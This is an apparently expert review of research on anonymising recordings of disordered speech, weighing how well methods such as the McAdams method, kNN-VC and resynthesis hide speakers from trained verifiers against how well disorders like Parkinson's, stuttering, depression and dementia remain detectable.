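| McAdams method | 36.6% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 32.2% |
| McAdams method, verifier also trained on anonymised speech | 7.1% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 12.0% |

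Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues argue from the fourth row that anonymising patients' speech is feasible. If someone searched all 2,742 speakers for one person using original speech, the verifier would wrongly accept about 110 people, based on the whole dataset's EER of 4.0%. After the McAdams method, the EER is 32.8% and the verifier would wrongly accept about 898, which the team considers too many to check by hand. A search among the 78 people with dysphonia would return only about 30 names, so the team advises clinics to publish large datasets.

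The calculation ignores that an attacker would start with the highest-scoring candidates. The bigger problem is the verifier, a three-layer network trained on original English audiobook recordings. The paper mentions fine-tuning it to recognise specific speakers, but describes no training on anonymised speech for this test. The attacker was therefore lazy-informed at best on the scale that the challenges use.

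The vocoder-only row shows how easily such a verifier fails. Vocoding alone is meant to return the same voice, yet the EER for cleft lip and palate more than tripled, probably because the verifier had not been trained on speech with traces of the vocoder. The same weakness may explain why a pitch shift of one semitone seemed to hide people as well as the McAdams method did. That shift would lower a woman's voice from 206 hertz to about 195, which is too small a change to disguise her much.

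Franzreb and colleagues raise this objection to the German study, and the German team's own results support it. In its "inversion test", the team trained a second verifier on the same audiobooks in both original and anonymised form, and the EERs fell to between 7% and 12% (last row of the table). The abstract's headline figure, an increase in EER of up to 1,933%, is for dysarthria. Against the second verifier, that increase was 332%. The list of about 30 names for a patient with dysphonia would shrink to about eight.

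Even the second verifier was a fairly weak attacker. It used the same older network design and had learned from healthy English voices altered by the McAdams method, not from German patients' voices. The stronger attacker in the 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge recognised speakers almost as well after the McAdams method as before it.

That result doesn't transfer directly, because the challenge attacker trained and tested on the same kind of speech, English audiobooks. Someone attacking a German clinic's data would have to find suitable training speech, and couldn't use the words to tell adult patients apart, since they all read the same fable. But the German study used a narrower range of α, which should make the method easier to defeat, and its adult patients were easier to recognise before anonymisation than the challenge's readers. A modern attacker would therefore probably bring the EERs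 for adults well below 10%.

### Whether a detector still finds the disorder

For each disorder, the team used three-second spectrograms to train a network originally built to classify photographs. The team trained a new detector for each kind of anonymised speech, so the results apply only to retrained detectors.

The main score was the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random patient as more likely to be ill than a random healthy person, where guessing gives 50%.

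| AUROC | Dysarthria | Dysglossia | Dysphonia | Cleft lip and palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Vocoder only | 96.5% | 97.9% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Pitch shift and vocoder | 90.6% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| McAdams method | 94.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.4% |

The McAdams method caused only small losses in detection, and dysglossia gained a point. Dysarthria lost the most. The detector's miss rate for dysarthric patients rose from about 6% to 11%, which would matter in screening. For all patients and healthy speakers pooled, anonymisation lowered the AUROC from 97.1% to 96.1%.

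The team also fixed α at values from 0.5 to 1.0 and trained new detectors at each. In the study's supplement, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues give these scores:

| α | Dysarthria | Dysglossia | Dysphonia | Cleft lip and palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.9 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 96.3% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
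| 0.6 | 96.1% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

The EER rose steadily as α moved away from 1, but the detectors' scores followed no clear pattern. For dysarthria, the strongest distortion gave almost the same score as the original recordings. The team concludes that the best α differs by disorder, and recommends values between 0.75 and 0.9 overall.

In the top row, where α = 1, the method changes nothing because an angle raised to the power 1 stays the same, so the output should be nearly identical to the original recording. Yet the dysphonia score was 2.9 points lower than on original speech, the worst result for that disorder at any setting, and the dysarthria score was 1.2 points higher. Training a new detector on practically the same audio therefore seems to shift the score by one to three points. Every change under the randomised McAdams method falls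 within that range, including the loss for dysarthria and the gain for dysglossia, so retraining alone may explain them.

The team repeated each test 50 times on random samples of speech from the same test speakers, so the paper's extremely small p-values reflect how stable the score is for those people. They give little indication of how the score would change with other patients or another round of training. The dysphonia test included only 49 people.

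### Age, sex and headsets

The McAdams method affected men and women somewhat differently. In dysarthria, the detector's AUROC fell from 96.8% to 92.8% for men but only from 99.0% to 97.8% for women. In dysphonia, it fell by about two points for men and rose by about one for women, but the group included only eight women, of whom perhaps two or three were in the test. For adults and children as a whole, the AUROC fell by less than a point.

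Anonymisation raised the speaker verifier's equal error rate (EER) from 1.3% for adults and 6.2% for children to about 32% for both. The team takes this as a sign that anonymisation protects all ages equally. However, a verifier trained on anonymised speech still recognised adults more accurately, with an EER of 8.3% for healthy adults and 14.9% for healthy children. The protection probably looked equal because the first verifier handled anonymised speech poorly at any age.

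The detectors may also have learned something other than the disorder. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out that the healthy adults were 24 years old on average and the patients about 60, so a detector could do well just by estimating age. The authors agreed that this could bias some of the adult results, but replied that the children's groups were balanced and that they had added an age-matched Spanish dataset.

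Only the patients with dysarthria wore the same headset model as the healthy adults, so a detector could also partly recognise dysglossia or dysphonia by the microphone. The McAdams method keeps the residual, and the microphone's noise should largely survive with it. The detector's performance fell most for dysarthria, where the headset offers no clue.

The cleft result is more convincing because the test was much larger, with 381 speakers, and the average ages were closer, at 10 for patients and 13 for controls. The McAdams method barely changed the score.

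The Spanish test is less encouraging than the team suggests. It used recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people of matching age and sex. A program had to predict a number, which the paper describes as the longest time a person could hold a sound. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values on original speech, 0.57 with α fixed at 0.8, and 0.42 with a random α. The share of the variation that the program explained, which is the square of the correlation, therefore dropped from about 50% on original speech to 18% with a random α. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues write that this aligns well with the German results, but no German detector lost anything close to that much. Anonymisation seems to harm predictions of a measurement on a scale more than yes-or-no diagnoses.

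### Earlier evidence from voice conversion

In *Self-Supervised Speech Representations Preserve Speech Characteristics while Anonymizing Voices*, Hernandez, Pérez-Toro and colleagues (2022) tried a different kind of anonymiser. A large pretrained speech network encoded each recording, and a converter turned the encoding into speech in the voice of one fixed man or woman. They built converters on several pretrained networks and tested three of them on English recordings of people with dysarthria.

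For seven speakers with moderate to severe dysarthria, the best of the three methods, which used a network called XLSR, raised the equal error rate (EER) from 16.5% to 43.5%. *Anonymizing Dysarthric Speech* (Hernández, Pérez and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports the same figures. The verifier was again trained only on original speech, and it performed poorly on these speakers even before conversion.

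The team trained simple detection classifiers on one group of features at a time. Articulation features describe the energy where the vocal folds start or stop vibrating, and prosody features describe melody, loudness and rate. Phonation features describe irregular vibration, and phonology features describe where and how the mouth forms each sound. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Features | Original | XLSR | Wav2Vec | UniSpeech-SAT |
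|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 88% | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| Prosody | 85% | 81% | 75% | 83% |
| Phonation | 82% | 76% | 75% | 74% |
| Phonology | 74% | 74–75% | 74–75% | 74–75% |

Phonation scores fell six to eight points with every converter, while articulation and phonology scores were largely preserved. This is expected from a system designed to discard the patient's own vocal-fold signal and keep the speech sounds.

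But the design has a serious flaw, because Hernandez and colleagues converted only the speakers with dysarthria and not the healthy speakers. A classifier could therefore separate the two groups partly by detecting the conversion. This would raise accuracy, so the losses are probably real, but the good scores for articulation don't prove that the dysarthria survived.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues on programs that diagnose COVID-19 from anonymised speech. As they note, COVID-19 isn't a speech or voice disorder, so the study has less bearing on the patients considered here.

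### What listeners and a doctor heard

A detector can succeed on a recording that a clinician would find useless, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested human listeners. They took 30 speakers from each of the four patient groups and two control groups, 180 in all, and anonymised one excerpt of three to four seconds per speaker with the McAdams method. Ten listeners heard both versions of each excerpt and picked the one they thought was the original. Five were native German speakers, and four had at least eight years of experience in speech processing or in assessing voice and speech.

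Listeners correctly distinguished anonymised recordings from originals 91% of the time on first hearing and 93% when they could replay them, compared with 50% for guessing. Native speakers did better than the others at first (94% against 87%), while professional experience made no difference. The processing is therefore easy to hear, but the team did not test whether people who knew the patient would still recognise the voice.

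The listeners also rated how natural and clear each recording sounded. After anonymisation, the average rating fell from 79 to 49 out of 100. The drop was 26 points among experienced listeners and 33 among the others.

Finally, the panel's phoniatrician, also one of the paper's authors, graded the severity of the disorder in all 360 recordings from 0 to 3.

| Group | Original picked out, first hearing | Fall in quality | Same severity grade | κ |
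|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | 96% | 34 | 26 of 30 | 0.87 |
| Dysglossia | 89% | 26 | 26 of 30 | 0.93 |
| Dysphonia | 86% | 23 | 27 of 30 | 0.94 |
| Cleft lip and palate | 88% | 33 | 19 of 30 | 0.57 |
| Healthy adults | 90% | 36 | 23 of 30 | 0.29 |
| Healthy children | 95% | 30 | 23 of 30 | 0.17 |

The last column is a measure of agreement, the quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (sum of squared grade changes) / (sum expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated)

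A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values above 0.81 are conventionally called almost perfect agreement, and the values for dysarthria, dysglossia and dysphonia are all above that.

The cleft group did clearly worse. Eleven of its 30 speakers changed grade, all by one step. The expected sum, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is about 26, so κ is 1 − 11/26, or roughly 0.57. In the dysphonia group the expected sum is about 52, because the grades ranged more widely, and eleven one-step changes would have given a κ of 0.79. The cleft group's κ is therefore low both because its grades changed more often and because most of them were 0 or 1 to begin with. A similarly narrow range of grades explains the very low values for healthy speakers.

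Of the 36 speakers whose grade changed after anonymisation, 33 sounded worse. The doctor attributed this to processing noise that resembled mild hoarseness. Fourteen healthy speakers who had sounded normal in the original recordings now seemed to have a mild disorder.

A mild grade is weaker evidence of a cleft after anonymisation. On the original recordings, the doctor heard some disorder (a grade of 1 or more) in 11 of the 30 young people with a cleft and one of the 30 healthy children. On the anonymised recordings, the doctor heard it in 17 and eight. In this sample, the share of those graded 1 or more who had a cleft therefore fell from 92% to 68%.

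Conversely, only two patients with an audible disorder, both in the cleft group, sounded healthy after anonymisation. The team reports this as two out of all 120 patients, but 49 of them already sounded healthy in the original excerpt, so the rate should be two out of 71.

#### What one doctor and four grades can show

One experienced doctor graded both versions and mostly reached the same judgement twice. This doesn't show that two clinicians would agree if one heard the original and the other heard the anonymised version, and the team acknowledges that nobody has repeated the result with other clinicians. The doctor also didn't grade the same original recordings twice, so it isn't clear how much of the change in the cleft group is ordinary inconsistency, though the consistent upward drift suggests that much of it has another cause.

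The doctor's grades for the original and processed recordings may have agreed partly because the doctor remembered the first grade when giving the second. Each speaker's two recordings appeared as a pair of numbered files, though the doctor was supposed to grade each on its own. Earlier in the study, the same doctor had picked out the original in 98% of pairs. Someone who can hear which version is processed can make allowances for it, or give the second file the same grade as the first. A stricter test would have separated the two versions by several weeks.

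The scale is also coarse. A patient whose hoarseness improves noticeably in therapy may stay at grade 2, so the anonymiser could erase that improvement without changing any grade. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues accept that anonymised recordings may be unsuitable for judging treatment or following a voice over time with precise measurements.

### Why the disorder matters

The McAdams method changes the filter but barely changes the source. Dysphonia is a disorder of the source, which fits with the doctor's nearly unchanged grades. Listeners also found dysphonic recordings the hardest to tell from their anonymised versions, perhaps because a little added noise is less obvious in a voice that is already rough.

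Nasal speech, common with a cleft palate, is more likely to be distorted. Air resonating in the nose adds energy at low frequencies, often around 250 hertz, where the McAdams formula causes large shifts. The α values in the German study would move a 250-hertz resonance to between 315 and 447 hertz. A detector can learn the new position during retraining, which may be why its score held up, but doctors have learned what a cleft sounds like from unprocessed voices. Even so, the noise that sounded like hoarseness seems to have caused more trouble than any change in nasality.

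Dysarthria can affect articulation, voice, melody and rate at once, so almost any change to the signal alters some part of it. The McAdams method preserves its slow or uneven timing, which may have been enough for the doctor to keep grading it consistently.

The results for dysglossia are harder to explain. The disorder distorts speech sounds and resonance, which the method alters, yet both the detector and the doctor performed well. The team suggests that anonymisation removed differences between speakers that had been interfering with detection. But the gain was only about one point, and the different headsets may have helped.

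A vocoder trained on healthy speech causes other problems. Passing recordings through HiFi-GAN with no other changes lowered the cleft detector's performance by six points but the dysphonia detector's by less than one. HiFi-GAN was trained on English recordings of healthy speakers, which are a poor match for German children whose consonants leak air through the nose.

The McAdams method and voice conversion therefore disadvantage different patients. The McAdams method preserves hoarseness but barely hides the speaker from a trained attacker. Voice conversion can hide the speaker better but replaces the vocal-fold signal a laryngologist needs to hear. Franzreb and colleagues cite DDSP-QbE's listening test as evidence that hoarseness and tremor can survive conversion when developers model them explicitly. The German doctor graded only recordings processed with the McAdams method.

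## Whether markers of timing, fluency and language survive anonymisation

A voice converter that discards a patient's hoarseness can still copy the length of every pause. Signs of illness in the timing of speech should therefore survive conversion better than signs in the voice itself, and signs in word choice may survive even transcription. The best evidence concerns Parkinson's disease, because Franzreb and colleagues measured both disease detection and privacy on the same patients, testing privacy with an attacker trained on each anonymiser's output.

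### Parkinson's disease

The team used two Spanish-language datasets, PC-GITA from Colombia and Neurovoz from Spain. People in PC-GITA read sentences aloud, while those in Neurovoz repeated popular sayings after hearing them, so that poor eyesight would not affect the results. Both datasets also contain monologues of about half a minute in which speakers describe their daily routine or a picture.

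The researchers anonymised the recordings with kNN-VC, which rebuilds speech from slices of another person's voice, and with transcribe-and-resynthesise. For kNN-VC, they used the voices of 17 Colombians and always matched the patient's gender. They tested the detector after training it on original speech and again after training it on the anonymiser's output. The table gives the detector's F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, and the equal error rate (EER) for the patients.

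| Recordings | Anonymiser | F1, detector trained on original speech | F1, detector retrained | Patients' EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-GITA sentences | None | 79 | – | 1.2% |
| | kNN-VC | 54 | 76 | 21.2% |
| | Transcribe-and-resynthesise | 49 | 53 | 38.4% |
| PC-GITA monologues | None | 80 | – | 1.5% |
| | kNN-VC | 55 | 74 | 10.2% |
| | Transcribe-and-resynthesise | 35 | 49 | 30.3% |
| Neurovoz sentences | None | 86 | – | 1.6% |
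| | kNN-VC | 70 | 82 | 24.7% |
| | Transcribe-and-resynthesise | 35 | 64 | 58.5% |
| Neurovoz monologues | None | 85 | – | 0.0% |
| | kNN-VC | 70 | 78 | 16.6% |
| | Transcribe-and-resynthesise | 54 | 59 | 51.2% |

On speech converted with kNN-VC, a detector retrained on the converted speech lost 3 to 7 points, while one trained on original speech lost 15 to 25. A patient therefore can't disguise a recording with kNN-VC and expect an existing detector to work on it.

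A detector trained only on speech anonymised with kNN-VC also worked on original recordings of fixed sentences, scoring 78 on PC-GITA and 81 on Neurovoz. On original monologues, it scored 64 and 56. A hospital could perhaps train a detector on anonymised sentences and use it on patients' real voices, but not for free speech.

Transcribing and resynthesising speech removed most signs of Parkinson's. Even the best F1 score, 64, may be weak evidence that any signs survived. If the team calculated F1 for the patients alone rather than averaging it over both groups, a program that labelled everyone a patient would score about 65 on Neurovoz, where nearly half the speakers have the disease.

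Cui, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger comparison, *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data*, which tested five anonymisers on 14 clinical tasks and trained a new detector each time. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of patients and healthy people classified correctly. On Neurovoz it was 86.2% for original speech, 84.3% after conversion into another voice, and 51.5% after resynthesis, which is close to guessing.

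#### Which features kNN-VC changes

To find out what a retrained detector could still use, Franzreb and colleagues compared 35 acoustic features of the PC-GITA monologues before and after kNN-VC. They used two measures. The earth mover's distance shows how far the values of a feature have moved. With the original values x and the anonymised values y each sorted from lowest to highest, it is:

distance = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

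The team first scaled each feature by its spread in the original speech, so a distance of 1 equals one standard deviation. Mutual information shows how well the original value of a feature predicts the anonymised one:

information = Σ p(x, y) × log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

The measure is zero when the two values are unrelated. An anonymiser that raised everyone's pitch by 30 hertz would produce a large distance between original and anonymised pitch without losing any information. A detector trained on original speech might then fail, although one retrained on the anonymised speech could succeed.

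| Feature | Distance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of pauses | Below 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Variation in the length of pauses | Below 0.08 | 1.80 |
| Average pitch | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Variation in the irregularity of vocal-fold closures | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Average energy contour (loudness) | 1.51 | 0.00 |
| Average rate of change of pitch | 2.78 | 0.01 |

kNN-VC kept the pauses but smoothed the pitch. It also removed the patients' own loudness, and the anonymised speech had more energy on average, probably because the target speakers were healthy. A therapist training a patient to speak louder could not measure progress from such recordings, because faint and strong voices would come out about equally loud.

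The figure for average pitch may be inflated. The team always gave men a man's voice and women a woman's, so some of the information that survived may just be the speaker's gender.

Most features of articulation and of the vocal folds had mutual information below 0.10. Franzreb and colleagues infer that these features aren't crucial for detecting Parkinson's, since detection still worked without them. That holds for a yes-or-no answer, but a clinician judging how badly a patient slurs would mostly be hearing the consonants of a healthy Colombian speaker.

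#### How private "viable" is

The team concludes that detecting Parkinson's while protecting privacy is "viable" with a suitable anonymiser. The detection scores support this for retrained detectors, but the privacy figures are harder to judge. kNN-VC raised the patients' EER from under 2% to between 10% and 25%, which is a real gain but not strong anonymity.

Suppose an attacker knows that someone is one of 50 patients in a dataset. At an EER of 10.2%, the verifier wrongly accepts about five of the other 49 and accepts the right one 90% of the time, leaving a list of about six names. At 24.7%, the list has about 13 names, and the right one is missing a quarter of the time. If the attacker had four independent recordings of the patient, the EER would fall from 24.7% to about 9% under the simple averaging model described earlier.

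A stronger attacker would probably recognise patients more accurately. The team trained its verifier on anonymised English audiobooks and then on Spanish ones, with no disordered speech, and expects that adding such speech would help. On other Spanish audiobooks, the same verifier had an EER of only 2.4% against kNN-VC. Audiobooks give an attacker more speech and more varied words, but part of the gap between the two results probably arises because the verifier was not trained on patients. The verifier also uses the design from the 2024 challenge, which newer verifiers have beaten.

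The monologue figures may overstate the risk of re-identification, since the attacker matched two halves of one recording. "Viable" seems a fair description for a hospital sharing recordings with a research partner under contract, but not for one publishing them.

Transcribing and resynthesising hid the speakers much better, but not perfectly. In PC-GITA the patients' EER stayed at 30% to 38%, so the transcripts kept some trace of the speaker, but almost none of Parkinson's. In Neurovoz the attacker could only guess, but the sentences may have kept some trace of the disease. The information that remains in a transcript seems to depend on the dataset as much as on the method.

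### Stuttering

The signs of a stutter all involve timing, so the choice of anonymiser matters more here than for almost any other disorder.

Hintz, Bayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of pathological speech on speaker anonymization*, compared two ways of hiding the identity of people who stutter. Voice conversion keeps the timing of their speech, and the researchers suggest it for uses such as self-help training apps, which must detect the stutter. Resynthesis protects identity better, but Franzreb and colleagues, citing another comparison by the same group, report that it can remove the stutter entirely.

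Therapists often describe severity as a percentage:

syllables stuttered = stuttered syllables / all syllables × 100

Someone who stutters on 24 of 300 syllables has a score of 8% syllables stuttered. A converter that copies timing should leave the score about the same, while synthesising speech from a transcript with the stutters removed would reduce it to about zero. The effect on blocks, in which speech stops altogether, is the hardest to predict. A person may strain or gasp during a block, and a converter that builds its output from fluent speech could replace these sounds with silence, which a therapist might count as an ordinary pause.

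A proper test would ask clinicians to mark each sign before and after anonymisation. Ghosh and colleagues used a suitable checklist to test their DDSP-QbE converter on elderly and disordered speech. Two speech-language pathologists rated 12 attributes, including repeated words, repeated sounds, blocks, fillers such as "um", and strain. But the team did not test the converter against an informed attacker, and no published study appears to do so while also counting stuttering events before and after anonymisation.

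Such an attacker might find people who stutter easier to recognise than fluent speakers, since the converter would preserve each person's pattern of repetitions and blocks. Replacing the original durations would help hide that pattern but would also alter the stutter in the recording.

Losing the stutter is a failure if the recording is for a therapist, but someone leaving a voicemail for an employer may prefer to sound fluent. *FluentSpeech* (2023) describes a program for the second case, in which one network finds the stuttered stretches and another generates fluent speech to replace them.

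This removes the disorder from the speech but keeps the speaker's identity, the reverse of what a clinic wants when it shares recordings. It could also mislead a therapist if a video-call service applied it without telling anyone, because a patient who stuttered as badly as ever would sound cured.

### Illnesses that also show in the words

Depression and dementia affect both what people say and how they say it. Resynthesis keeps only the words, so it can help show which of the two a detector uses.

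Cui and colleagues tested resynthesis on Italian recordings of people with and without depression. Most of the speakers did two tasks, an interview about daily life and a reading of one of Aesop's fables. After resynthesis, a depression detector remained accurate on the interviews but fell to chance on the fable. Everyone read the same words in the fable, so any sign of depression had to be in the delivery, which resynthesis replaces.

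The table gives balanced accuracy for this and other tasks. The detectors were retrained for each anonymiser. Guessing would score 50%, or 33% in the two tests that distinguish between Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment and healthy ageing.

| Condition and task | Original | McAdams method | Voice conversion | Transcribe-and-resynthesise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, interview (Italian) | 85.3% | 80.0% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
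| Depression, reading (Italian) | 69.9% | 67.5% | 72.4% | 51.6% |
| Depression, mixed tasks (Chinese) | 78.2% | 80.7% | 77.3% | 84.2% |
| Suicide risk, describing oneself (Chinese) | 66.8% | 64.1% | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| Alzheimer's, describing a picture (English) | 75.7% | 71.1% | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| Alzheimer's, mixed tasks, three groups (Chinese) | 76.5% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| Alzheimer's, reading, three groups (Spanish) | 44.8% | 50.3% | 39.9% | 39.6% |
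| Language impairment in children, storytelling (English) | 84.9% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Words alone seem to be enough for several of these tasks. In the Chinese Alzheimer's recordings, resynthesis lowered performance by about one point and voice conversion by more than eight, even though conversion keeps the pauses. Conversion may do worse because it damages the words. A speech recogniser's transcripts of the converted speech differed from those of the originals in 36.5% of characters, compared with 4.8% for the resynthesised speech. This comparison is biased towards resynthesis, because resynthesis starts from the recogniser's own transcript.

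Many of the differences are too small to interpret. The English Alzheimer's test had only 48 people, so each person accounts for about two percentage points. Results on the Spanish reading test were barely better than guessing even with the original speech, so there was little signal for anonymisation to remove. The Italian interviews also include the interviewer's speech, so the detector may have learned something from the questions.

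Words alone aren't always enough in free conversation either. The detector sorted callers to a Chinese psychological support line into three levels of crisis. Its balanced accuracy fell from 76.5% to 63.3% after resynthesis, although the transcripts had hardly changed. The result varied widely between test groups, but it fits the idea that a caller's tone conveys information beyond their words.

#### Suicide risk

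An earlier study by the same group, *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025), looked only at suicide risk. It used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents describing themselves, 53% of whom were at risk according to a standard interview. A detector was right 70.2% of the time on original speech, 68.0% after the best voice converter, and 65.8% after the best resynthesis. Averaging the predictions from the two anonymised versions gave 69.2%.

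The team takes this as a sign that voice and words complement each other, which is plausible. But a hospital using the combined method would have to release two versions of every recording, and the team tested the privacy of each version separately. An attacker with both could use the pitch and timing from one and the clearer words from the other. The two-point drop for voice conversion was not statistically significant, but three training runs are too few to show that nothing was lost. In the larger 2026 study, a different voice converter caused a statistically significant drop of about four points on the same adolescents.

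In 2026 an expert compared 350 pairs of original and anonymised recordings from this dataset and found the same division. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how much relevant information had survived, the meaning of the words scored 4.78 and the sound of the voice 3.56. The expert did not try to judge anyone's suicide risk from the anonymised recordings, so the ratings are impressions and do not show that a diagnosis would be preserved.

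#### Whether these tests measured privacy

None of these results on depression, dementia and suicide risk came with an adequate test of privacy. To choose an anonymiser for each task, Cui and colleagues required an EER of at least 20%, but they measured it with a verifier not trained on anonymised speech. They also tested what they call a semi-informed attacker, which had an average EER of 33.8%. This attacker was trained only on resynthesised audiobooks, although they used other anonymisers for some tasks. It also compared original recordings with anonymised ones, whereas an informed attacker would anonymise both. The 2025 study has a similar weakness, and its verifier already had an EER of 18.5% on the original recordings.

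Ravuri, Gutierrez-Osuna and Chaspari (2022), in *Preserving Mental Health Information in Speech Anonymization*, trained a network to rebuild speech so that it kept signs of depression but not the speaker's identity. The study, which used interviews with 107 people, is one of the few to try to predict severity. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.52 before anonymisation and 0.55 after. But a classifier still identified the right speaker 35.9% of the time, down from 51.8% before anonymisation, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

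The correlation is also suspect. The team cut the recordings into overlapping slices of about a tenth of a second and split them at random between the training and test data. Neighbouring slices share most of their sound, so the program could have identified the speaker and reproduced their score from the training data. When the team passed original speech through its vocoder without anonymising it, the correlation fell to zero, so a drop after anonymisation could come from the unfamiliar sound rather than a loss of clinical information.

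Kenne, Anaadumba and Alam (2026), in *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*, tried to hide the words in recordings while keeping pauses and pitch. They added a disturbance wherever important words occurred, until a speech recogniser got every word wrong. A dementia detector scored 79 on the altered speech, compared with 83 on the original. The disturbance degraded patients' recordings more than those of healthy people, which may have helped the detector. The privacy test is uninformative because the verifier could not recognise speakers even in the original speech, where its equal error rate was 53%. The team also tested whether the words were hidden using only a speech recogniser, and a human eavesdropper might have understood much more.

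Two other methods protect the detector's data but do not give a clinic an anonymised recording that a doctor could listen to. Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou (2024), in *Prosody-Driven Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection*, altered speaker vectors to keep information about speaking rate and pauses but remove information about loudness, which differs strongly between speakers. The dementia score fell from 81 to 73, and the EER rose from 35% to 43% against an attacker that had not adapted to the change. Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023), in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, trained a depression detector to rely less on who was speaking. The detector scored 73, and the accuracy of speaker identification halved.

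#### Names and life stories

If the words carry the diagnosis, they must stay in the recording, even though they often identify the patient. Cui and colleagues used a language model to find names, places and telephone numbers, then covered them with noise or removed them from the transcript before resynthesis. On the support-line calls, the model found these details with an F1 score of 86. Removing them did not significantly worsen detection of the level of crisis.

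Names are easier to remove from a transcript than life stories, which also identify people. Rewriting the whole transcript could hide more, but Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) note in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* that nobody had tested this on conversations, and that it might obscure the turns of phrase a psychiatrist listens for.

No published study appears to have anonymised speech from people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder and then measured both how well the disorder can still be detected and how well an informed attacker can identify the speaker. Nor does anyone seem to have checked whether anonymised speech can show that a patient's depression is lifting or their dementia is getting worse. Following patients over months would be the most useful test for a clinic, but the repeated recordings would also make privacy weakest.

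### When the patient wants to hide the illness

Some people would rather hide their illness than their identity. *ClaritySpeech* (Woszczyk, Aloufi and Demetriou, 2025) describes people with dementia whose speech could reveal their condition on a podcast or a call to the bank. An employer might discriminate against them, or a fraudster might target them as easy to exploit. *DiDOTS* (2024) adds the risk that an insurer refuses cover.

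*DiDOTS* trains a small language model to paraphrase transcribed sentences, removing signs of dementia while keeping the meaning. It paraphrases each sentence separately, so a story that wanders from one sentence to the next may still reveal the speaker's dementia.

*ClaritySpeech* applies the same idea to sound. A recogniser transcribes the recording, a model based on *DiDOTS* rewrites the text, and a synthesiser converts it to speech in a copy of the speaker's voice. On one dataset, the average number of pauses per segment fell from 1.66 to 0.60. Speaker vectors from the original and new recordings had a cosine similarity of about 0.50, compared with 0.12 when the synthesiser used an unrelated voice, so the result still resembled the speaker.

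As with identity, how well this hides the illness depends on the attacker. Three dementia detectors, one using the sound, one the words and one both, had an average F1 score of 70 on original speech. On *ClaritySpeech* output, the average fell to 49 when the detectors had trained only on original speech, but just to 65 when they had also trained on such output. An insurer that knew about the program could therefore recover most of the signs of dementia it was meant to hide.

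The paraphrasing step also shows how much the words alone reveal about dementia. Detectors that used only the text scored 72 on average for the original speech, 68 after resynthesis alone, and 59 when paraphrasing was added. A clinic that shares resynthesised speech to protect its patients' identity should therefore assume that the transcript can still reveal dementia.

Rewriting the words would be dangerous in a consultation. If a patient said, "I took the, the white one, yesterday, or was it Tuesday?", a fluent version might read, "I took the white pill yesterday." The doctor would lose a sign of memory trouble and might act on a date the patient was not sure of.

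## Training and running AI systems on anonymised speech

A clinic can anonymise speech before sending it to an existing AI system or before releasing it to train a new one. An existing system, such as a transcription service, uses a model trained on natural speech, so it has to process an unfamiliar kind of sound. A model trained on anonymised recordings can adjust to the anonymiser's distortions, but in use it will probably have to process patients' undisguised voices.

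### How retraining repairs performance

A speech recogniser learns where the formants of each vowel normally lie. The McAdams method moves them, so the recogniser confuses one vowel with another until developers retrain it on the new positions. This is how retraining recovered most of the lost words in Patino and colleagues' tests. But retraining can't restore a distinction that the anonymiser has erased, such as the difference between a slurred "s" and a clear "sh" if both come out as the same sound.

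The VoicePrivacy organisers have changed which use of anonymised speech they test. After the 2020 contest, Tomashenko and colleagues trained a recogniser on anonymised audiobooks, using the same recipe as for the original recogniser. The organisers made this the official test in 2022, but in 2024 they went back to a recogniser trained on unaltered speech. A low word error rate from 2022 therefore suggests that an anonymised collection would be good training material, while one from 2024 suggests that an existing recogniser can transcribe anonymised speech.

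Retraining helps developers and attackers for the same reason, since a network can learn whatever regular traces the anonymiser leaves behind.

Most research still tests anonymised speech on ready-made models, which *Anonymization, Not Elimination* criticises as a partial view of its usefulness. The paper also points out that anonymisers can interrupt the flow of the sound or make voices too alike. Both problems could matter more when training a model than when running one. For example, a ready-made recogniser can transcribe many patients who have been given the same voice, but a recogniser trained only on that voice may struggle with others.

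A clinic that wants to release training data also has to choose an anonymiser for a particular purpose, and Cui and colleagues built a program called CASA to do this. It takes a written description of a clinical task and its privacy requirements, plans how to change the voice and the words, and revises the plan until the result meets the requirements. Learning from earlier tasks reduced the number of revision rounds by 31.3%. CASA met the requirements for both privacy and detection on all 14 of the team's tasks, while no single anonymiser did so on more than eight.

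Some of that lead may be luck, because detectors' scores vary between training runs and a program that tries several plans can keep one that scored well by chance. The privacy requirement also relied on a weak attacker. A collection prepared for one task may be useless for another. For example, resynthesised interviews can train a depression detector, but they carry no information about whether the speaker was hoarse.

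### Teaching a recogniser to understand aphasia

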